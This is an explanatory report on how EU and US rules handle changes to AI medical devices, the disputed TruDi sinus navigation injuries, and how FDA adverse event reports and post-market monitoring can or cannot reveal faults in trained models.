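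Under Article 111(2), a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design. It must then comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

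The rule gives makers a reason not to change old models. Suppose a maker learns in 2029 that its model misses small tumours in dense breast tissue. The regulation does not specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change. If it does, the maker cannot release the improved version until the whole product complies with the AI Act. The maker may prefer to add a warning to the instructions, even if retraining would protect patients better.

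The omnibus also rewrote the duties of companies that supply AI models to device makers. Under the new Article 25(4), the supplier and the device maker must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the AI Act. This could help a maker that builds on a foundation model and has never seen its training records. But the agreement has to cover only what compliance requires, which may be less than an investigator wants after a failure.

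### The proposed revision of the device rules

Under the Commission's December 2025 proposal, notified bodies would sort changes into three groups. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes them as changes a maker can make without notifying the notified body, changes it can make without prior approval, and changes that need prior approval. Where appropriate, the maker and the notified body would agree on a change control plan. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that the maker could then make the agreed changes to a device or a quality system without further approval.

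This would bring EU law much closer to the American system, but a private notified body, chosen and paid by the maker, would agree to the plan instead of a public agency. The Commission counted 51 notified bodies designated under the Medical Device Regulation, and they could set different standards for what a plan must contain. The proposal would counter this by strengthening the group that coordinates notified bodies and having it report to the MDCG. The *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (European Commission, 2025) would also require notified bodies to have procedures for talking with makers before and after an application, and the two sides could discuss a plan in these talks.

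The proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the high-risk requirements have to be set through the product's own law. Article 43(4) would therefore no longer apply to devices, and makers would depend on the change plans in the device rules.

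On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament also voted by a large majority to move devices out of Section A through the omnibus, but the final text left them there. Taylor Wessing expects lawmakers to debate the question mainly during the revision of the device rules.

Industry groups such as MedTech Europe argue for a single set of rules, so that makers do not have to satisfy two laws on the same subject. MedTech Europe (2026) also supports a clearer line between changes that need approval and those a maker can make without notice. Medical Device Network reports that one commentator welcomed handling AI within the device rules, with the "major caveat" that it was unclear when or whether this would happen. A recital in the omnibus makes the opposing argument that the AI Act adds to product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable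 behaviour. For retraining, the case for a single test is strong, because the question under both laws is whether the new version is still safe and does what the maker certified. Moving devices to Section B could still weaken protection if the device rules did not take over the AI Act's requirements for training data and logs.

As of early December 2026, the revision is still a proposal. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on a final text before it becomes law.

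### Retraining a chest X-ray model for a new scanner

A locked model in class IIb might, for example, mark possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. Several hospitals buy a new brand of scanner, and the model starts missing more cases on images from the new scanners. The maker collects X-rays from them, retrains the model and tests the new version on images from both old and new scanners.

If the maker retrains the model in December 2026, only the device rules apply. Retraining can also change the model's output on the old scanners, so the maker has good reason to treat it as a change that could affect safety and performance. If its arrangements with the notified body require approval for such a change, the maker submits the test results and waits for a decision. If the model is on sale under a certificate from before 2021, the maker may lose the right to keep selling it after retraining, unless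 a national authority has accepted the retraining as a corrective action.

If the maker retrains the model for new scanners in 2029, the requirements also depend on when the model first went on sale. If it was sold before August 2028, the maker must decide whether retraining is a significant change to the design, which would bring the whole device under the AI Act. A newer model will already have been assessed under that Act. If its file described retraining for new scanners and the initial assessment covered it, the maker needs no new assessment under the Act. If the file did not mention it, the maker needs one only if the update affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In every case, the maker must also apply the test in the device rules, unless the revision has become law by then and the notified body has agreed to the update in a change plan.

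In the United States, a maker whose authorized plan lists the new scanner could release the retrained model without a new application once it passed the tests in the plan. In the European Union, the same maker may still need its notified body's approval under the device rules, even if it planned the update from the start.

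## A surgical navigation system whose injuries have no agreed cause

In October 2021 the device company Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a system that guides surgeons through the sinuses. TruDi had been on sale for about three years. In the four years after the announcement, the FDA received many more reports of TruDi malfunctions and injuries than before, and two patients who had strokes after sinus operations sued Acclarent. The company denies their allegations, and no court or regulator appears to have decided whether the machine learning contributed to any of the injuries.

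The fullest public account is Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which draws on FDA reports, court filings and interviews. Reuters could not verify the patients' allegations, partly because protective orders blocked its access to some of the evidence.

### What TruDi does and what changed in 2021

The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. A surgeon operating there through the nostrils can see little of what lies behind the bone, so a navigation system tracks each instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient's head. According to *TruDi Navigation System*, Innolitics' copy of FDA clearance data, TruDi is intended to guide instruments to a target by reference to rigid anatomy that it can match to a CT or MR scan.

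To display the position of an instrument, the system must match the scan to the patient's head, follow any movement of the head and locate the instrument's tip. An error in any of these steps puts the tip in the wrong place on the screen, even if the system contains no trained model.

The machine learning added in 2021 does a different job. According to a LinkedIn post by Acclarent that Reuters found, it identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and works out the shortest usable route from one place to another, both chosen by the surgeon. The surgeon might choose the nostril and a blocked sinus, and the software would draw a route between them. If the model mistook one structure for another, the route could run through tissue the surgeon should avoid.

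According to Acclarent's description, the learned function does not locate the instrument, but most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about the instrument's location. The model could still have contributed, either by drawing a route that led a surgeon towards an artery or by producing output that other parts of the software relied on. The public descriptions are too brief to rule out either possibility.

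It is also unclear whether the FDA reviewed the model before surgeons used it. The agency cleared version 2 of TruDi in January 2020 and version 3 in July 2023, and Acclarent announced the AI between those dates. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the January 2020 clearance for software version 2.3.1, which was in use in 2023. Acclarent may have decided that it could add the model without a new application, or it may have obtained a separate clearance. The FDA (2023) issued the version 3 clearance four weeks after the date of the application, and according to an automated summary, the clearance does not mention a training set.

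### Reports before and after the change

Reuters counted eight reports from the years before the AI was added, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. From late 2021 to November 2025, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people. The reported injuries include a leak of cerebrospinal fluid (the liquid around the brain) through the nose, a puncture of the base of the skull and the two strokes.

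| | Before the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | About 3 years | About 4.1 years |
| Reports | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | 2.7 | 24 |
| People injured | 1 | At least 10 |
| People injured per year | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Reports per year rose about ninefold and injuries about sevenfold. The injury figure is uncertain because only one injury was reported before the change. With one more, the rise would have been less than fourfold. In both periods, about one report in ten involved an injury, so reported problems became more frequent but not more severe.

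Three quantities determine how many reports arrive in a year:

reports per year = operations per year × problems per operation × share of problems that someone reports

The number of reports is public, but the number of operations, the risk in each operation, and the share of problems that hospitals report are not. If surgeons performed three times as many operations with TruDi after 2021, and hospitals became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold without any change in the risk to a patient.

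The number of operations matters most. If surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations a year before the change, the rate was 2.7 reports per 1,000 operations. With 9,000 operations a year afterwards, the rate would have stayed the same. With 3,000, it would have tripled to about 8, and with 20,000, it would have fallen to 1.2. The same 100 reports could come from a device that had become more dangerous or from one that had become safer. No public figure for TruDi operations appears to exist for either period.

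The reports are also weak evidence. The FDA cautions that they often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several for one incident, and that nobody can use them alone to assign blame. Even a reliable count of operations would show whether the risk had changed but not why, because the maker may have altered other parts of the software at the same time, and surgeons may have begun to use TruDi in harder cases.

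### Two strokes and two lawsuits

In June 2022, Erin Ralph had a balloon sinuplasty in Fort Worth, Texas, an operation in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. According to her lawsuit, TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and damage to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and a stroke. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon, on 19 May 2023 according to the AI Incident Database. Her suit alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during the procedure and that she had a stroke that day.

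Before suing, Ralph tried to find out whether she had a case against Acclarent. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, by the appeals court judge Walker (2024), lists the possible causes Ralph wanted to investigate. The surgeon might have made a mistake, the specialist monitoring her nerves might have misread the signals or failed to pass on a warning, or TruDi might be defective, particularly in its use of AI.

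Ralph already had an affidavit from the surgeon and testimony from the monitoring company. Her lawyer told the trial court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", while the company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working properly. The lawyer called this evidence inconclusive. The lawyer also said that Acclarent had recalled the product without explaining much about why, or about what adding AI had done.

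She therefore asked the court to make Acclarent answer questions under oath and hand over documents. Her lawyer wanted to know who had supplied the AI and who had checked that the software was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses". Acclarent offered a written statement naming the supplier and addressing whether the FDA had approved the AI. Her lawyer argued that only a deposition would ensure the information was accurate and complete.

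The trial court granted her request on 29 April 2024, Bishop recounts in *AI Litigation Update*. On 7 June, two weeks before Ralph's deadline for suing, the appeals court told the trial court to withdraw its order. Walker held that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning Acclarent before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on the company. The decision did not address what had injured her, and she had to decide whether to sue before she could see the evidence that might have shown whether the device was at fault.

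Ralph sued in Dallas County. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) cites a January 2025 motion in which she asked the court to compel the surgeon, who is not a party to the suit, to provide evidence.

Fernihough's suit, in federal court in Fort Worth, alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave that warning. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent measured. It could mean that the model mislabels one structure in five or that its outlines overlap 80% with an expert's, and the dangers to patients would differ.

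Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi from Johnson & Johnson in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra sees "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. Both suits were continuing in February 2026, and neither court appears to have ruled on the cause since.

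### What else could explain the injuries

The simplest explanation for the rise in reports is that surgeons used TruDi more. Recall records give a rough idea of how widely it had spread. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle*, a copy of FDA data, shows that a recalled TruDi instrument had gone to six states by March 2019. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* shows that by November 2021, a recall of the same family of instruments covered 39 states and 1,543 units. The comparison is crude because a recall lists only faulty stock and the earlier one covered just three lots.

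Reporting probably increased too. Acclarent began the November 2021 recall about a month after it announced the AI. A surgeon who learns that an instrument may show the wrong position has a new reason to look for errors and report them. The lawsuits and the publicity around AI could have had the same effect later.

Surgeon error is harder to assess. Damage to nearby structures is a known risk of sinus surgery, with or without AI. ENTtoday's *What are the adverse events related to balloon sinuplasty (BSP)?* (2020) summarizes a review of 211 adverse events reported to the FDA between 2008 and the start of 2019, involving balloon devices from three makers. Cerebrospinal fluid leaks were among the most common. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, which might suggest a problem with technique, but a surgeon who often operates with TruDi is also more likely to encounter any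 fault in it. The surgeon reportedly believed the artery was nowhere near, which is consistent with either a false position on the screen or a misreading of a correct one.

Faults in the tracking hardware are the best documented. The March 2019 recall, more than two years before TruDi gained AI, concerned calibration errors that made the system display the direction of an instrument's tip incorrectly. The 1,543 instruments recalled in November 2021 were also miscalibrated, and the recall notice listed carotid artery damage, optic nerve damage and cerebrospinal fluid leaks as possible results. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, 0 Degrees* records the same kind of fault in another 265 instruments in July 2024. In October 2025, according to RegDataLab (2025), Integra recalled 1,198 adapters because TruDi might not meet its accuracy specification when hospitals used the adapters with certain patient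 trackers.

An ordinary software fault can produce the same symptom. In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals to stop using a TruDi curette, a scraping instrument, with software version 2.3.1, because the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change". The fault involved only particular curettes, which suggests that the software misrepresented the tool, not that the model misinterpreted the patient's anatomy. Acclarent identified the combination of curettes and software that failed and replaced the software with version 2.3.2, much as device rules expect.

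None of these recalls explains either stroke. Ralph's operation came seven months after the November 2021 recall began, and Fernihough's came four months before the curette recall. The public accounts do not reveal which instruments the surgeon used or which software version was running.

The case for blaming the learned function rests mainly on timing and on the allegations in the lawsuits. The timing is weak evidence because the recall of miscalibrated instruments began at almost the same time. The public evidence points more clearly to tracking faults than to the model, but this may partly be because recall notices describe calibration errors, while nobody outside the companies appears to have published a test of the model.

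### The evidence that would separate the explanations

An investigator with full access could probably rule out several of these explanations without a mechanistic explanation of the model.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations each month | Whether problems per operation increased | Hospitals, and the maker through its sales records |
| System log and software version | Which functions were on, and what position the screen showed | The hospital or the maker |
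| The instrument and its lot number | Whether its calibration was wrong | The hospital, or the maker if the hospital returned it |
| The patient's scan | Whether the model mislabels this patient's anatomy when the software runs again | The hospital has the scan and the maker has the software |
| The same case with the AI function off | Whether the displayed position or route changes | The maker |
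| The surgeon's notes and any video | What the surgeon saw and did | The surgeon and the hospital |

An investigator can start with the log, which shows whether the surgeon switched on the path function. If it was never on, the model did not draw a misleading route. If it was on, the maker can run the same software on the same scan with and without the function. If the displayed position is wrong both times, the fault is probably in the tracking. If the position is right but the route crosses an artery, the model is probably the cause. If both are correct, the investigator has to look more closely at what the surgeon did.

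Rerunning the software cannot recreate where the instrument really was in the patient's head. A scan taken after the injury shows where the artery was damaged, and the investigator can compare that point with the instrument position in the log. Without a log, it may be impossible to tell whether the display was wrong or the surgeon misread it.

The evidence is spread across several organizations. Acclarent says it did not design TruDi, which implies that another company holds the design records. The FDA's data list Biosense Webster as the original applicant for the January 2020 clearance, and the agency addressed its 2023 letter to Acclarent through Biosense Webster's Israeli company. The AI may have come from another supplier, since Acclarent offered to identify one. The product has also had a new owner since 2024.

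The maker should already have done some of this work for its complaint files, which patients cannot read. Integra may have investigated thoroughly before stating that there is no credible evidence, but the public has only its conclusion. The surgeon also has an interest in the outcome. Reuters found he had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

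### Heart monitors and fetal scans

TruDi is one of dozens of AI devices that people have reported to the FDA. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115 of the reports, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share could be higher, because a nurse or surgeon who reports a malfunction may not know whether a model was involved. Like the TruDi figures, these totals do not include how often anyone used the devices, so they cannot give a failure rate.

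At least 16 reports concern Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which are implanted under the skin to detect abnormal rhythms. Medtronic uses a trained model to reduce false alerts and warns in its product literature that the model can misclassify real abnormal rhythms or pauses. The reports alleged that monitors had failed to recognize such events, but none mentioned an injury.

Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data, and it had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents. This is a much more definite explanation than anyone has given for TruDi, probably because a heart monitor records the signal it analyzes, so a specialist can later check the model's output against the recording. Sinus surgery leaves no comparable record of where an instrument was.

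The LINQ review still depends on Medtronic's word, because the company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident. Even if the count is right, it does not explain why the model missed the one event. One confirmed miss in 16 reports is also weak evidence of how often the monitors miss abnormal rhythms, because nobody reports a missed event that neither the patient nor the doctor notices.

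The report about Sonio Detect, which helps doctors analyse prenatal ultrasound images, directly blames the algorithm, alleging that it "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The article dates the report to June 2025, although a caption gives June 2022. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to take any action.

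A specialist with the original images and labels could check this complaint quickly, because a wrong label is visible on the image. The report describes no harm to patients from the error. In the TruDi cases, the injuries are serious, but nobody has shown which part of the system, if any, caused them.

### Fewer AI specialists at the FDA

When a company denies that its model contributed to an injury, the FDA needs people who can test that claim. Many of its specialists worked in the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability, which had grown to about 40 people by early 2025. A former employee told Reuters that the specialists tried to "break" the models in devices by testing them in many clinical situations, and checked whether performance got worse over time. They also explained the technology to senior regulators.

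In early 2025 the Trump administration began cutting these teams. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the division lost their jobs or chose to leave. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled since the cuts, and one former reviewer warned that the agency was now more likely to miss problems.

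These accounts, from current and former employees, do not show that the cuts affected any investigation of TruDi. Most of the reported injuries, including both strokes, happened or may have happened before the cuts. But losing staff leaves the agency more dependent on what manufacturers tell it. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, made a similar criticism of the approval process, which does not require most makers of AI devices to test them on patients.

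The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and continues to recruit AI specialists. Reuters does not report how many it has hired, so it is unclear how much of the lost expertise the FDA has replaced.

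## What injury reports to the FDA reveal about AI devices, and what they miss

The reports about TruDi could not show whether its model had harmed anyone. Reports about other AI devices have the same weakness because they often lack basic details and each describes a single event. Some faults in a trained model appear only when someone compares its outputs with the outcomes of many patients, and the reporting system does not collect such comparisons.

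### Who must report, and when

Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires device makers, importers, and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes to file reports. Doctors' private offices are exempt, though doctors and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
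| Importer | To the FDA and the maker within 30 days | To the FDA and the maker within 30 days | To the maker within 30 days |
| Hospital | To the FDA and the maker within 10 working days | To the maker within 10 working days | No duty to report |

Manufacturers must report sooner, within five working days, if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A report is due even if it is only possible that the device contributed to the harm, and user error counts as a contribution.

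A maker does not have to report an event if someone qualified to make a medical judgment reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to it, but the maker must keep the information that person used. The copy of the rules on CustomsMobile gives physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as examples. None of these jobs requires knowledge of how a model learns from data.

Even a serious error may never lead to a report. If a model misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, doctors at another hospital may find the cancer a year later and not think to ask about the software.

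### How a report records the cause

A report combines a written account with standard codes. The FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* lists seven categories of code. Three of them cover what kind of investigation the maker carried out, what it found, and what it concluded about the root cause. The FDA's codes match those of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators.

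Under the IMDRF (2026) guide to the codes, a maker can file its first report before it knows the cause, using the code "Conclusion Not Yet Available". The final report should replace this code with a conclusion, but that conclusion can be that the maker does not know the cause. The code "Cause Linked to Device but Unable to Trace More Specifically" suits cases like the guide's fractured catheter, which seemed to have broken from repeated bending, though the maker could not determine a definitive root cause.

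The code "Cause Not Established" is harder to interpret, because it also covers investigations that find no problem with the device. In one of the guide's examples, a patient died after a defibrillator correctly withheld a shock. In another, a hospital reported that a patient monitor's alarm did not sound, but the maker found the monitor working properly. Both cases get "Cause Not Established" together with the finding "Device Problem Excluded", which was new in 2026, according to the release notes from IMDRF (2026). Anyone who counts "Cause Not Established" in older reports to learn how often makers fail to explain a fault will therefore also count devices that had no fault.

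Two of the codes used in injury reports mention AI. One is a finding, "Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified", and the other is a conclusion, "Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process". Oracle's *IMDRF/FDA codes updates* lists both as additions from March 2022. The 2026 release added no new terms for device problems or conclusions. Neither AI code mentions drift, so a manufacturer whose model became less accurate after a hospital changed its scanners would have to choose a more general term or attribute the problem to training.

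The guide illustrates the use of the AI codes with an invented case. Software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays fails to flag a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who later needs intensive care. The investigation finds that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the model classified certain cloudy patterns, common in this lung disease, as normal variation. The maker finds the problem only in version 2.3, which followed an update to improve detection of other conditions.

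This is the closest thing to an official sample answer for an AI failure, and it contains no mechanistic explanation. The root cause IMDRF accepts is a shortage of elderly patients in the training data and a type of image that the model misreads. The problem appeared after an update, but if the shortage caused the miss, earlier versions might have missed the same case. The maker could check this by running them on the same X-ray.

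It is unclear how often makers use the AI codes. Those codes belong to the fields for findings and conclusions, which are not covered by FDA counts of the problems described in device reports from April to August 2026. None of the most common problem terms in these counts mentions AI. The second most common, with 156,996 entries, is "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which can include both a wrong score from a trained model and a wrong number from a simple meter.

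In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which combines reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. It was due to replace MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports that researchers have used for decades, in May. The new system is meant to publish reports in real time instead of every three months. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warned companies that the new system would no longer support some of the codes in electronic device reports. Faster publication could help researchers notice a cluster of failures sooner, but the reports will still lack any details that the reporter left out.

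### What 943 reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2010 and 2023 with 943 device reports from the same years. About 91% of these reports describe malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports for devices without AI.

Most of the reports concern very few products. The paper attributes more than 98% of them to fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, in which the four most-reported types of product account for 776 reports, or 82%. Still, two products account for 63%. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples has 319 reports, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor has 275. If each report concerns one device, at least 472 of the 823 devices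 had no reports.

As with TruDi, calculating failure rates from these counts would require knowing how often people used each device. Babic and colleagues add that the makers with the most reports may simply be the most diligent about reporting. Many of the Dario reports describe user mistakes, such as testing with an expired cartridge of strips. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, has only two reports, but both describe an emergency alert that did not reach the right person. That failure could kill a patient if it happened again.

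The absence of reports is even weaker evidence of safety. Babic and colleagues imagine software for sorting emergency patients so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. The doctors have no reason to report a malfunction, so the maker has nothing to pass on to the FDA.

The reports that do exist often lack the details an investigator would need first:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
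|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the paper's counts (610 of 943 reports) give 65%. With either figure, AI devices do worse on every line. These gaps matter more for a trained model than for a simple device such as a hose, because a model's accuracy depends on where it is used and on which patients. Without a date and a place, nobody can check whether a failure followed a software update or the arrival of a new scanner.

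Part of the difference may have little to do with AI. Dario sells its monitor directly to consumers, and its reports make up 29% of the sample. A person at home is less likely than a hospital to answer a manufacturer's questions. In one report, Dario said that the user "refused to troubleshoot" and that the company did not have enough information to investigate.

Poor reports are also a problem for devices without AI. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports, each of which covers several events. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended its main summary programme, but it kept allowing such reports through exemptions it never made public. In 38% of the summary reports, the maker chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. In another 11%, the maker wrongly stated that the report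 covered only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

Even a complete report may not be enough to tell whether the model played any part. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and classified 108 (25%) as potentially related to AI. Another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to decide.

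### An analyst's mistake and two unrelated deaths

Babic and colleagues also found reports with misleading categories. On 18 January 2019, a patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries. The result was negative, but the patient later developed serious chest pain. Doctors discovered that the result had been wrong and urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart. HeartFlow reported the case as an injury, and its investigation then traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake, not to the software.

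Babic and colleagues consider "injury" an inaccurate label here because the device did not cause the harm. But the reporting rules cover user error, and a maker has to report before it can be sure of the cause, so HeartFlow appears to have been right to file. An injury report does not establish that the model failed, and anyone who counts injuries in the database without reading the written accounts would wrongly blame the software for this one.

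The case also shows that investigators can sometimes trace an AI device's wrong answer to its cause without examining the model. Once HeartFlow had found a human error that explained the result, it did not need to explain how the model had computed it. The only public evidence for this explanation is HeartFlow's own account. If analysts routinely help produce the company's results, their mistakes are also faults in the product, and corrective action should make them less frequent.

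The only two deaths in the sample come from reports about the Dario monitor, and neither was attributed to the device. In November 2018, a caller told the company that a user had died, and later clarified that the death was unrelated to the device. In February 2019, another user's spouse reported the user's death and said that the user had many health problems and that nothing suggested the device was involved.

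Babic and colleagues want an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before the maker files its report. That would improve the records, but it could also delay warnings that makers must now send to the FDA within weeks.

### A fault that only a group of patients can show

Babic and colleagues give an example of a fault that no individual report could reveal. A model estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This may not be an error, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy.

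Suppose the model gives the same 80% score to 100 patients, but only 30 have the disease. If the score were right, about 80 would have it. Chance would typically move that number by about four, since the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. A result of 30 is more than twelve standard deviations too low, which is too far to be chance.

Such a model is badly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, the predicted risk matches how often the disease occurs, so about 80% of patients with a score of 80% have the disease. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, and even a perfectly calibrated model could have produced the result for any one of the 70 healthy patients. Reports on all 70 would not prove the fault, because someone would also have to count the 30 patients for whom the prediction was right, and nobody reports correct predictions.

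Besides being well calibrated, a useful model must give higher scores to patients who have the disease than to those who do not. If the model had given all 100 patients a score of 30%, it would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped the doctor decide which of them to treat.

A well-calibrated model can become inaccurate through drift, and Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In concept drift, the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the disease changes. For example, 80 out of 100 patients with a certain cough and fever might have pneumonia. If a new virus then spreads that causes the same symptoms, only 30 of the next 100 patients with them might have pneumonia. The model receives the same inputs as before, so it still predicts an 80% chance of pneumonia.

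In covariate shift, the relationship stays the same but the mix of patients changes. Suppose instead that the symptoms mean pneumonia in 80% of younger patients but only 20% of older ones, who often have other lung problems. A model trained almost entirely on younger patients gives everyone a risk of 80%, which is about right while the hospital's patients are mostly young. Then the hospital starts to treat mostly older people, though the risk in each age group hasn't changed. If 17 of the next 100 patients are young and 83 are old, the model predicts 80 cases of pneumonia, but the expected number is 17 × 0.8 + 83 × 0.2, or about 30.

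Both cases produce the same 30 out of 100, but they call for different responses. The hospital can detect the change in its mix of patients from their ages alone, which it knows on the day it treats them. It can then restrict the model to younger patients while the maker collects data on older ones. To detect the effect of the new virus, the hospital needs to know who really had pneumonia, and the maker has to teach the model the new relationship. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by comparing error rates by age and over time. This establishes a useful cause without explaining the model's internal workings, but only if someone has kept the results for all the patients.

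The third fault that Babic and colleagues discuss is instability, when similar patients get very different results. A skin cancer model might rely on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and give false alarms more often in paler patients as a result. Computer scientists define a model as stable if the difference between two outputs is no more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the two inputs. Checking this requires results from at least two patients, so a report about one patient cannot show that another person with almost the same mole got the opposite answer.

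### Measuring performance after release

The alternative is to measure a model's accuracy continuously, on every patient or on a regular sample. The best-known example of what this can reveal came from a hospital, not the FDA. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

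Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. A randomly chosen patient with sepsis got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

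No single missed case could have shown this, because doctors expect any warning system to miss some patients. Wong and colleagues needed the scores and outcomes for all patients, including those the model had judged correctly. In 2022 Epic released a revised model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training may improve accuracy at each hospital, but it also makes a test at one hospital weaker evidence about the version running at another.

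The FDA has been using guidance to move towards continuous measurement. In January 2025 it published a draft on managing AI devices from design to use, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Solaiman notes that the draft discusses plans for monitoring devices after release to detect and respond to drift. The FDA specifically invited comments on this approach, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*. In September 2025 it asked the public more broadly how to measure AI devices in everyday use and what should trigger a response when performance falls.

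The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. It put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal year 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. An international draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), also treats monitoring and evaluating real-world performance as separate steps in the life of an AI device.

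Babic and colleagues propose a more modest change to the existing system. Every three months, makers would report any significant update to the training data and any substantial change in where or on whom people use the device. They would also check whether similar patients get similar results. A label like the nutrition facts on food would tell doctors which patients the maker had tested. If a maker had tested its model only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a doctor in California would know to be careful about using it on a young Black woman. The researchers acknowledge that a maker cannot report a change it does not know about. If a hospital's patients gradually became older, for example, the maker might never report it.

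Measuring a model's performance requires both the maker, which has the model, and the hospital, which has the patients' outcomes. Those outcomes may be incomplete. A hospital usually takes a biopsy only if something looks suspicious, so it learns much more about a model's false alarms than about the tumours the model misses. Treatment can also distort the results. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, which makes the successful alert look like a false alarm.

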